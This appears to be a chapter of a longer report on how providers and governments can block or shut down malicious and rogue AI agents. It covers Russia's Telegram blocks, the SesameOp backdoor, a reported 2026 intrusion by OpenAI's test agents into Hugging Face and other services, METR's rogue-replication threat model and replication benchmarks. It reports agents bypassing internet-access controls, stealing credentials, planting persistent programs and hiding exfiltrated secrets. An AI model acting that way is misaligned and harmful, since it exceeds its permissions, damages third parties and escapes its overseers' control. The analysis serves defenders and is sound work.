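The four governments had not found a way to pick out Signal's traffic, but Google and Amazon could, because they decrypted the requests and knew which customer each one was for. They could stop the practice without blocking any popular site and with little effect on most of their other customers.

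Ending domain fronting badly hurt Signal's users, since many of them had no other easy way to use the app. Tor Project's *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web* says that Tor received no notice and had no quick fix for people living under repressive governments. The change also hurt hackers. TechTarget's *Domain fronting* cites a report by the security company FireEye that APT29, a hacking group linked to the Kremlin, had used the technique for at least two years. Google could have kept it for Signal and refused it to spies, but then it would have had to defend that choice to the governments whose blocks it was helping people evade. Even some toolmakers thought the arrangement could not last. Psiphon's *Why You Don’t Need Google’s Domain Fronting* (2018) calls it a half measure that used Google's infrastructure without asking Google.

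### Eighteen million addresses

On 16 April 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing a Moscow court's order to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to give its encryption keys to the security services. Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the regulator blocked addresses belonging to those clouds too. By 18 April it had blocked about 16 million internet addresses, according to experts cited in *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app* (Vasilyeva and Ebel, 2018). By 26 April the number was almost 18 million, but Telegram still worked.

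Alexander Zharov, the head of Russia's regulator Roskomnadzor, admitted that it had shut down entire networks, some with more than half a million addresses used by unrelated "law-abiding companies". *Russian Tech Firms Rebuke Regulator Over Telegram Ban* (The Moscow Times, 2018) reported that for a time the blacklist even included addresses of Facebook, Twitter and Yandex, Russia's main search engine. *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (Lokshina, 2018) describes a weekend in Moscow when Amazon, Google Search and an airline's check-in page were all down.

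Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of other disrupted services, including cinema tickets, card payments in shops, smart televisions and bicycle rentals. Some dental scanners stopped working because they could not check their licences online. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, and Meduza could not verify the cause of each failure, but the reports began after the blocking started.

Some of the damage was indirect and probably unforeseen. Many Russian websites used Google's reCAPTCHA, which checks that a visitor is human, and it stopped working for many people when the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked Google's addresses. The association of motor insurers blamed this for a fall in online sales to a quarter of their usual level on 23 April. Coub, a video site, switched off its spam checks and reportedly got thousands of fake accounts.

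The regulator also asked Amazon and Google for help. Talks with Amazon had produced nothing by 26 April, "perhaps for political reasons," it said in The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Both companies moved against domain fronting that same month, but Signal's timeline suggests that Russian pressure was not the cause. Google was discussing the matter before the block began, and Signal's own publicity prompted Amazon's email. TechTarget, however, mentions political pressure as a possible motive for Google.

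Russia lifted the ban on 18 June 2020. Officials said they did so because Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, was willing to fight terrorism and extremism, according to Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020). By then the regulator had cut its blacklist to about 650,000 addresses, and Telegram's Russian users had grown from about 15 million to 30 million, according to Pigman's *In memoriam* (2020). The ban hadn't stopped that growth, though the app might have grown as fast without it. Zharov and several ministries had also stayed on Telegram.

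When Russia tried and failed to block Telegram in 2018, many of its networks lacked equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself as well as the address. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the failure pushed the Kremlin to build a far more effective system, which it has since used against Facebook, YouTube and others. The regulator Roskomnadzor confirmed on 10 February 2026 that it was slowing Telegram down, according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026). A full block followed. Kyiv Post's *Russia Introduces Full Telegram Ban Nationwide* reports that about 95% of attempts to connect failed without a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. Many Russians still use Telegram through VPNs, but the second block disrupted it far more than the first. Blocking a large service has serious drawbacks, but a government can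 reduce them by spending years on better equipment.

### Orders in an OpenAI account

Companies can face a censor's problem on a smaller scale when malware on their networks gets its instructions from ordinary cloud storage or code-hosting sites. Blocking those sites would also cut off staff who need them for work. In 2025, malware was found using an AI service in the same way.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting access to a computer. Microsoft's incident-response team found it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an organisation where the intruders had been present for several months, apparently to spy. The backdoor used an OpenAI account through the Assistants API, an interface that let customers' programs set up custom AI assistants and store messages for them. The intruders used the interface only to pass commands to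 the backdoor and collect the results, and no AI model took part in the attack.

Microsoft told OpenAI what it had found, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI identified one API key (the credential that a customer's program uses) and the account it belonged to, and disabled both. The account had made only a limited number of calls to OpenAI's systems and had not used OpenAI's models. The interface had worked as designed, so there was no flaw to repair. OpenAI was already planning to retire the interface in August 2026.

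The organisation could have blocked OpenAI at its own firewall, but that would also have cut off any staff who used ChatGPT. Disabling the account probably inconvenienced only the intruders. But OpenAI was unlikely to notice the account on its own, because a customer who makes a few calls and never runs a model doesn't stand out. The organisation could spot the malware but couldn't disable the account, so the intruders kept using it as a mailbox until somebody connected the account to the malware. Closing the account also didn't remove the malware from the organisation's computers.

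Unlike a national censor, a company can inspect its own machines. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a network connect to OpenAI, from how many devices and on how many days. A web browser on that list is normal, but an obscure system program may deserve a closer look. The company can then stop that program without blocking everyone else's connection.

### When is a block worth it?

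A block is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does to legitimate users. Suppose that an activity does H dollars of harm a day and a block would stop a share p of it. If the block costs each of n legitimate users an average of c dollars a day, the condition is

p × H > n × c

Roskomnadzor's 2018 block of Telegram failed this test even if we accept the government's view of the harm. Telegram kept working, so p was close to zero, and a block that doesn't stop the activity fails the test however large H is.

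A responder should compare a block with narrower actions as well as with doing nothing. In a made-up example, a swarm is using a code host that a million people need for their work, and each of them would lose $50 a day without it. Blocking the whole site would stop 90% of the harm but cost those people $50 million a day in total. Suspending the swarm's known accounts would stop 60%, at a cost of $1,000 to a few customers suspended by mistake. Deleting one message would stop 5% at no cost to anyone.

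| Action | Cost to legitimate users per day | Net benefit if the swarm does $1 million of harm a day | Net benefit if it does $200 million of harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the whole service | $50 million | −$49.1 million | $130 million |
| Suspend the known accounts | $1,000 | $0.6 million | $120 million |
| Delete one message | $0 | $0.05 million | $10 million |

Blocking the site is better than doing nothing once the harm exceeds about $56 million a day. It is better than suspending the accounts only once the harm exceeds about $167 million a day, because it prevents only an additional 30% of the harm. If the harm is between these figures, someone who compares blocking only with doing nothing will wrongly conclude that blocking is the best choice.

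The cost also depends on how long the block lasts. An hour of the same block would cost about $2 million, which could be a reasonable price for stopping a dangerous swarm while staff look for its accounts. Governments already put time limits on some bans. India banned Telegram for a fixed period in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is Telegram getting into trouble around the world?* (2026).

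The figures are rough. Russia's experience with reCAPTCHA suggests that blockers will underestimate n, because they don't know who depends on what. They also rarely bear the losses themselves. Roskomnadzor, for example, did not have to compensate insurers for their lost sales. But a provider that suspends good customers loses their business, and may become too reluctant to act. Some losses can't be measured in dollars, such as when a dissident loses their only safe way to reach a journalist.

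The rule also doesn't define harm, so a government that regards political dissent as harmful can apply it as consistently as a security team can. Anything that makes it easier to pick out agents' traffic on a large service may also make it easier to pick out people's traffic.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

An outside network operator trying to stop agents from using a code host or a package store would face the same problem as a censor. The connections are encrypted, the agents fetch the same software as human programmers, and the traffic often comes from cloud addresses that many customers share. Blocking the service would stop ordinary work, and blocking the addresses could affect as many uninvolved users as it did in Russia.

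The agents of 2026 did not always have this protection. Signal chose Google because governments depended on it too much to block it. The OpenAI agents seem to have used whatever they could write to, including the nearly abandoned DSE wiki. Collateral damage is a serious objection to cutting off a major code host, but not to acting against a swarm on a site like that wiki.

A block also does less to an agent than to Signal or the SesameOp backdoor, because the agent still has its task to pursue. In the rule, p will often be low for a block on a coordination channel, but it could be close to one for a block on the connection that carries a rented model's output to agents on a customer's own systems. The customer can cut that connection for its own agents. If a country cut it for everyone, it would also cut off all the developer's other customers there, when the developer could have suspended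 one account.

Service providers should also be more willing to help shut down a swarm. Amazon had little reason to help Russia block Telegram, and millions of Russians wanted the app to work. Hardly anyone wants a swarm to keep running, so SesameOp, where the victim's investigators worked with the provider, OpenAI, is probably a better guide than Telegram. But OpenAI was dealing with a stranger's malware in that case, and it was slow to act against its own agents.

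Agents also act much faster than providers did in the disputes over domain fronting. Microsoft took nearly three years to close one loophole on its own cloud, while the July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within hours. Checks like Amazon's can help against a swarm only if the provider builds them beforehand. Once a swarm is active, the provider can still suspend accounts if somebody can tell it which accounts the swarm is using.

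## What can cloud companies, code hosts and sandbox providers switch off?

Hugging Face locked the July agents out of its systems on 13 July 2026, a week before it learned whose agents they were. A provider is a company that supplies computing, storage, code hosting, sandboxes or model access. It can lock agents out because it controls its own accounts and machines, whoever is using them, but it usually can't stop the agents themselves. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI did not start ending the runs until six days after the lockout.

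### Locking out an unknown intruder

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the agents had spread through its internal systems over a weekend. The consultancy noze gives more exact times in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents first extracted internal data early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recovered action came a little under 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore probably detected the intrusion that Monday.

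According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack earlier, but nothing connected these signals or gave them the right level of urgency in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the company's AI security system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, the people who could have acted didn't know. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

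Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the machines they had taken over, and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Smaller measures would probably have failed. The agents had left self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so ending a program would not have been enough. They had also stolen a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign login tokens, which let them make new tokens. A provider in that position has to replace the signing key, because the agents could otherwise replace any token it revoked.

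None of this required knowing who the intruder was. On 16 July Hugging Face still couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open model with no restrictions. It also had trouble analysing the attack, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it thought would normally have taken days.

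The answer came on 20 July, when OpenAI asked about stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account where OpenAI had found the credentials.

### Two companies that hosted part of the attack

The storage account belonged to a customer of a storage company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". By 9 July the agents had a credential for the account that someone had left exposed on the internet. Over the next four days they used the account to store stolen credentials and material for their attacks. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the company beyond the use of this account.

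Once OpenAI had identified the account, it had the publicly accessible files preserved and then removed. Preserving them first mattered because they included the Hugging Face credentials. If the storage company had found the account first and wiped it, the agents would have lost their files, but OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

The other company was Modal, which rents out sandboxes. One of its customers had put an application online that ran any code a visitor submitted, without requiring a login. The agents were running commands there by 04:01 on 9 July and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) and stressed that nobody had broken into Modal's own platform. Hugging Face later corrected its account to say the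 same, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

Modal could presumably have ended the customer's sandbox at any time, but it would have needed a reason. The application belonged to CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, and existed to run strangers' code, so hacking commands would not have looked unusual there, just as they had not at OpenAI in June. Outgoing connections to dozens of unrelated websites might have been a better clue. In *a note on the hugging face agent incident*, Modal advises customers to require a login on anything public and to restrict outgoing connections to what the application needs. The customer could have taken both precautions beforehand without knowing anything about rogue agents.

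Forlini reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services. In the two cases that are public in any detail, the account holder's worst mistake was leaving something open.

### Six controls

| Control | What it stops | Speed once someone decides | What carries on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Everything the account does with that provider | Usually minutes | A model running elsewhere; the agents' other accounts | A link between the account and the activity |
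| Revoke a credential | New requests made with it | Usually minutes, longer if a service accepts old logins for a while | Programs already started; other credentials obtained with it | Only that the credential has leaked |
| Delete a repository or package | New downloads from that host | Minutes | Every copy already downloaded | That the contents are harmful |
| End a sandbox | The programs inside it | Seconds | The agent, which may get another sandbox | Which sandbox the agent is using |
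| Cut outbound connections | Contact with anything outside | Seconds to minutes | Programs inside that need no contact | That the machine has no need for the traffic |
| Limit spending | Use beyond the limit | Immediate to many hours, depending on how often the provider updates the bill | Everything below the limit | None, if the limit is already in place |

Revoking a credential is the easiest of these to justify, because a password that strangers can read is unsafe no matter who has used it so far. GitHub, the largest code host, already scans public code automatically for credentials and tells the companies that issued them, which can then revoke them. Amazon's cloud service restricts what an exposed key can do instead of disabling it, so that the customer's own programs are less likely to break. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent shared on 10 July came from a public dataset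 on Hugging Face, so a scan of the company's own datasets might have found them first.

Deleting a package can break software whose developers have never heard of it. In March 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an eleven-line component, from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Thousands of other programs depended on it, and many could not be installed for about two and a half hours, until npm restored it. A provider removing a malicious version of a popular package usually does better to leave the last good version in place.

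Cutting the network seems to have finally ended the agents' activity at Hugging Face. It suited the case well because the programs they had planted there were more like bots than agents, fetching orders from outside and doing little without them. The orders came through ordinary public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them, so blocking the addresses one by one would have been hopeless. A general cut doesn't require knowing the addresses, but it also stops any legitimate work those machines do over the network, and OpenAI's agents could keep working outside the disconnected network.

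Spending limits have had less attention. Willison (2026) wrote in the title of an October post that "we're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything". Budgets on the big clouds have usually triggered an email to the customer rather than stopped the spending, and Amazon has typically updated its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours.

At a hypothetical price of 5 cents an hour per sandbox, a swarm using 1,000 sandboxes would spend $50 an hour and reach a $500 limit after ten hours. If the provider updated the bill only every eight hours, the swarm might run for up to 18 hours. The July agents gained administrator-level control at Hugging Face in less time than that. A limit of 20 sandboxes at a time would take effect almost at once, but it would annoy customers who suddenly had a good reason to use 1,000, because they would have to ask first.

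A budget limit is better suited to slowing a swarm's growth. If agents ever obtained their own accounts and computing power, a cap on each new account would force them to keep opening more, giving providers more chances to notice them.

### Sandboxes that delete themselves

Many sandboxes last for minutes or hours and then disappear with everything in them. Any program that an agent forgot or deliberately left there stops without the provider having to act, and the next customer gets a clean machine.

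Ending a sandbox helps much less when the agent is still running, because the harness can request another. Hugging Face described the intruder as working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Ending one would have delayed that swarm by a few seconds and perhaps destroyed some unsaved work.

The evidence may also disappear when a sandbox expires. Investigators of an ordinary break-in examine the disk and memory of the machine the intruder used, but an expired sandbox has neither. Hugging Face was lucky to have logs. It reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage from its timeline quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had disguised much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators could find the rest only because they still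 had the logs.

Even complete logs are hard to read. SANS, a security-training organisation, notes that the more than 17,000 events in Hugging Face's logs were mixed with agents' monologues and test code that resembled malware.

Providers can keep most of the advantages by copying logs out of each sandbox as it runs and by freezing a suspicious sandbox instead of deleting it. They can also limit how quickly one account opens new sandboxes, which slows replacement. Keeping the logs for a month gives investigators that long to notice something wrong, but the logs may contain customers' private code and data, and a thief could steal a month's worth of it.

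### How fast can a code host remove a worm?

npm, which GitHub owns, has been through two tests of fast removal. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through it. The worm stole credentials from programmers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those programmers' own packages. GitHub says it learned of the attack on 14 September. In a statement about a week later, it reported removing more than 500 compromised packages and blocking new uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

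Blocking uploads probably did more to slow the worm's growth than removing packages. Each package that GitHub removed had already reached some programmers, and the worm could use their credentials to infect others. Blocking kept new infections out of the store, at least while the worm stayed recognisable.

GitHub also announced that it would replace npm's long-lived publishing credentials with ones that expire sooner. It set the deadlines weeks ahead to give programmers time to change their systems. A second version of the worm struck on 24 November, before the last of the old credentials were due to stop working on 9 December.

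This version spread faster, and security researchers counted roughly 800 infected packages. The worm published stolen credentials in public repositories on GitHub. The security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 of these repositories, belonging to about 350 users. At one stage, about 1,000 new repositories appeared every half hour. At a hundred deletions a day, the moderator of DSE wiki would have needed ten days to delete that many. A code host can delete repositories automatically, but it has to recognise them first.

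According to the software company PostHog, one of the victims, the worm released infected versions of the company's packages at 04:11 UTC. By about 09:30, PostHog had found and deleted them and revoked the credentials used to publish them. Five hours is quick for a response to a surprise attack, but it was long enough for anyone in Europe who updated their software that morning to install the worm.

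Deleting the repositories did not disable the leaked credentials. Three days after the attack, the security company GitGuardian found that several thousand of them still worked. The credentials had many owners and came from many services, and only those owners and services could revoke them.

Researchers at GitLab, a rival code host, found that the worm would try to destroy the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. They warned that deleting the repositories and revoking credentials in bulk could trigger this on thousands of computers at once. A provider can therefore do harm by acting quickly, before it knows how the software will react. The public record of the July agents includes nothing like this, but the worm's behavior is a good reason to study a sample, if there is time, before switching everything off.

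GitHub's upload filter worked because every copy of the worm was much the same. Agents can reword each message they post, so a filter for known text would catch fewer of their messages. Credentials that expire quickly would hinder both the worm and the agents.

### Would identity checks help?

Cloud companies often know little about a customer beyond an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have to record a customer's name, address, payment method and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from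 the identity checks.

The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the part about AI training. The identity checks are based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

Identity checks would have helped little in July, because the agents used other people's cloud accounts and, as far as the public record shows, opened none of their own. A provider that looked up the owner of the storage account would have found a customer with a leaked credential rather than OpenAI. The provider could still have asked that customer to change the credential.

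The checks would be more useful in the rented and self-hosted cases, where somebody has to pay for the chips. They would give investigators a name to start from and make it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name. To open its own account, an agent would need a stolen identity or a person willing to lend one. Criminals can get both, so the checks would slow a determined operator but not keep them out.

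The usual objections to identity checks are the cost, which burdens small providers most, and the risk to privacy. Journalists and dissidents sometimes have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names, and a store of identity documents attracts thieves. One reply is to check only the largest customers, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed something like this in 2023 for companies that rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. That would spare nearly everyone, but running a swarm takes far less computing power than training its model, so a swarm might stay below the threshold.

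### Labels for agents

Another way to find the person responsible is to label the agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems, outside the agents, for tracing what agents do and repairing the damage. Each agent would carry an identifier, which could link to information about how it works or whether anyone has certified it. A separate mechanism would tie its actions to a person or company that is legally responsible. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and, where possible, ways to undo an agent's actions.

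Identifiers would have been most useful on DSE wiki. The agents there had permission to read the web, so their developer, OpenAI, could in principle have labelled their requests. If OpenAI had added a label to each request as it left the company's network, the moderator could have reported that label on 2 June, and someone at OpenAI could have looked up the run. Letting each agent add its own label would be much less reliable.

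The agents at Hugging Face probably would not have carried a label. They had already got round the controls on their internet access, and an intruder using a stolen password has little reason to identify itself. Supporters of identifiers can reply that if most legitimate agents carried labels, providers could place tighter limits on unlabelled ones, for example by letting them read but not write. But providers would have to tell unlabelled agents from people, which is getting harder. The limits would also put pressure on hobbyists and small developers to register.

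A fixed number would also reduce privacy, because websites could use it to follow one person's agent around the internet. A developer could avoid this by using a new number for each session and keeping the list that links numbers to customers. But the site owner would then again depend on the developer to answer, and OpenAI took about 80 days to write to the wiki's host.

### Comparing notes

Sometimes providers already have the information they need but have not put it together. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. If Hugging Face's investigators had already spotted the name of the OpenAI server by then, and had mentioned it, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier, before agents took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

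A standard way of sharing abuse reports would make such luck less important. The most useful things to share are leaked credentials, account and server names, and times. GitHub's credential scanning shows that companies will routinely exchange such information when doing so takes little effort and protects their customers. It is harder to get companies to share reports about their own agents, because these may expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face was still asking OpenAI for the records of what OpenAI's agents had done, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to hand them over.

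Shared lists also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly reports a customer and five others automatically suspend them, the customer has to persuade six companies instead of one. Each report should therefore include its evidence and an expiry date, and each provider should decide for itself whether to suspend the customer.

Several companies sell faster responses. Mitiga, a security company, says in *Under 3 Minutes* that its product can respond to an agent attack within three minutes, including the time needed to decide whether the alert is real. If the vendor's figure held in an attack like July's, the response would come well before the 26-minute mark, when the agents were sharing working credentials. But Hugging Face had detection tools too, and their signals didn't reach the right people.

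A kill switch like the one MuleSoft sells can act only on agents and credentials that the customer has connected to it. A company can use it to stop its own assistants when they go wrong. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, because they were not Hugging Face's own, and it can stop an employee's unapproved agent only if that agent uses a connected account.

### Suspending the wrong customer

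Faster and more automatic suspensions will affect more innocent customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and agents are misusing 100 of them. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 90 accounts correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than nine out of ten suspended customers will have done nothing wrong.

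Closing an account by mistake can do its owner serious harm. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, which held his email, phone service and years of photographs. The police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. A small company that runs entirely on one cloud account could suffer as much harm within a day.

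Providers can reply that waiting for certainty also does harm, as Hugging Face found. They can also choose actions that are easy to reverse. Blocking an account from opening new sandboxes or making outgoing connections for an hour would delay most swarms, and a customer flagged by mistake would lose an hour of service rather than their business. But someone would have to review each case within that hour, so a provider with a thousand mistaken flags would need many reviewers.

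Better evidence would reduce mistakes. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An ordinary customer has no reason to use a password that the provider has hidden where only an intruder would look, so a single attempt to use it is much stronger evidence than an unusual amount of traffic. It still doesn't show who is at fault. If the attempt comes from a customer's account, that customer may be another victim, and the provider may learn more from a five-minute phone call with them than from closing the account.

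## What if the model runs where its developer has no control?

OpenAI could end the July attack because the agents ran on its own computers. If the same agents had run from a copy of the model on rented machines in several countries, OpenAI could not have stopped them directly, and each hosting company would have had to find and disconnect the agents on its own machines. This self-hosted case is the hardest for anybody trying to shut agents down.

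In all the 2026 incidents described so far, the agents reached other companies' servers, but the model kept running at OpenAI, and no public account mentions a copy of the weights leaving the company. The incidents show how persistent agents can be, but they are poor evidence of how hard self-hosted agents would be to stop.

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which is one of the two main ways that weights leave a developer's control. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. These open-weight models are useful to researchers and to companies that don't want to send their data elsewhere. But a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that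 tests advanced models.

The other way a model can end up outside its developer's control is theft. A thief has some reason to limit the number of copies, since a stolen model is worth less once everybody has it. But a stolen model may be stronger than any public model, so defenders could not count on having a better one.

Most self-hosted agents would still have a person in charge, and the police can look for that person much as they look for a botnet's operator. It is less clear what the police could do about agents that nobody controlled and that paid for their own computing power.

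### METR's argument

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR set out the standard version of this worry in November 2024, in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. (Wijk later helped to investigate the July attack.) They call agents "rogue" if no person or organisation controls them. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights of a capable model get out, through publication or theft.
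2. Some agents that run on those weights come to operate without anyone in control of them.
3. These agents earn or steal enough money to support themselves.
4. They turn the money into computing power and run more copies.
5. They spread over so many separate sites that the authorities cannot practically find them all.

Therefore, a large population of agents could keep running even though governments wanted it gone.

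METR found no decisive barrier to agents operating this way. It estimated that if agents took 5% of the money stolen through one common type of email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. After talking to experts, it concluded that sufficiently competent agents could probably hide most of their computing sites.

They disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 10,000 of the Nvidia chips that leading developers were using at the time. The income estimate would cover that many, which would cost about $175 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. An operation of that size would still be small by the industry's standards, since Meta alone planned to have the equivalent of nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

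People are likely to disagree about the conclusion because it needs all five premises, so modest differences over each one compound. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion 59%, while someone who gives each one 60% should give it only 8%.

The second premise is the oddest of the five because it requires agents to keep running without anyone telling them to. 80,000 Hours suggests they might do so because developers train them to solve problems very aggressively. That could explain why an agent would take more computing power during a task, but it explains less well why the agent would keep paying its bills for months after the task ended. A person could supply the motive by releasing agents deliberately, which *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) treats as one of the main scenarios.

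METR gave this threat lower priority in 2024 because it expected other dangers to appear at similar or lower levels of ability. An agent good enough to support itself outside could also do harm inside its developer's company, where it would have access to far more chips. METR's later work followed this judgement. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists industry-wide risk assessment, better predictors of dangerous abilities and tests of monitoring, and its 2026 study looked for rogue deployments inside AI companies. The July attack fits those priorities, since the agents did their damage from inside OpenAI.

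### Tests of replication

When METR wrote, researchers had done little to measure whether models could carry out the steps. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original study, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had more than a 50% chance on nine of the 20 groups.

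One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The standard suits an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the chances of one whose first failure would alert somebody.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top five models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to copy a model onto new machines and keep it there.

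The average understates the effect of that weakness, because replication in practice requires every stage to work in sequence. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is about 7%.

AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate. It cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the test or would try to.

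A newer test combined several stages. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Agents had to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns it into an agent. In one demonstration, copies repeated the process across three further steps.

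| Model | Weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% |

The highest score in the test was 81%, according to the blog Live in the Future. An agent that rents a closed model cannaccess that model's weights, so the closed models' scores reflect skill at the task rather than an ability to copy themselves. The open models' scores are more worrying for a shutdown because those models' weights are already public.

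The test conditions also favored the agents. The servers had weaknesses, the researchers told the agents to replicate, and the target machines had suitable chips, which are expensive. The result undermines the claim that no model can complete the technical steps, but it doesn't show whether agents could find money and avoid detection for months.

Anthropic has since tested a related ability, as described in its post of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Cadotte describes the work as contained tests of steps towards spreading between computing environments, and notes that showing that a deployed population evolves would require further evidence.

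In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 older studies on whether they measured what they were meant to, covered the whole ability and applied outside the laboratory. Autonomous replication was the only one of eight properties for which they rated the evidence "speculative", by which they meant that it was inconclusive, not that the danger was improbable.

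They reached the rating because the two studies they considered disagreed. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench suggested that models still fell short of this. The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Palisade notes that Pan's agents already had access to the target machine. A model could therefore pass that test and still fail at the stages before and after it. The review covers only models up to mid-2025, so it misses most of the improvement in Palisade's table.

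Uuk and colleagues add that the best evidence may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would release a replicating agent to see how far it got. Anyone who waits for a fully realistic test before preparing could therefore still be unprepared when a real incident happens.

### How far behind are open models?

A developer can withdraw its model, but that protects people only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. AISI has measured how long that takes for hacking skills. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on the company, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

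In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Through most of 2025, the overall gap had been 6 to 10 months.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the leading models, they would match the hacking skills of July's leading models between November 2026 and February 2027. This is a rough projection, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

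Each month of delay also covers more progress than it used to. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster rate, a model seven months behind the leader can manage tasks about a third as long, compared with more than half as long at the slower rate. A shorter gap in months can therefore leave defenders with as large a lead in ability as before.

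### Could the authorities keep rogue agents few?

Critics of METR's argument mostly attack the fourth and fifth premises. Their simplest point is that larger groups of agents are easier to notice. Ten agents might go undetected for a long time, but ten thousand would make many payments, send a lot of traffic and leave many victims who complain, all of which would give investigators more chances to find them.

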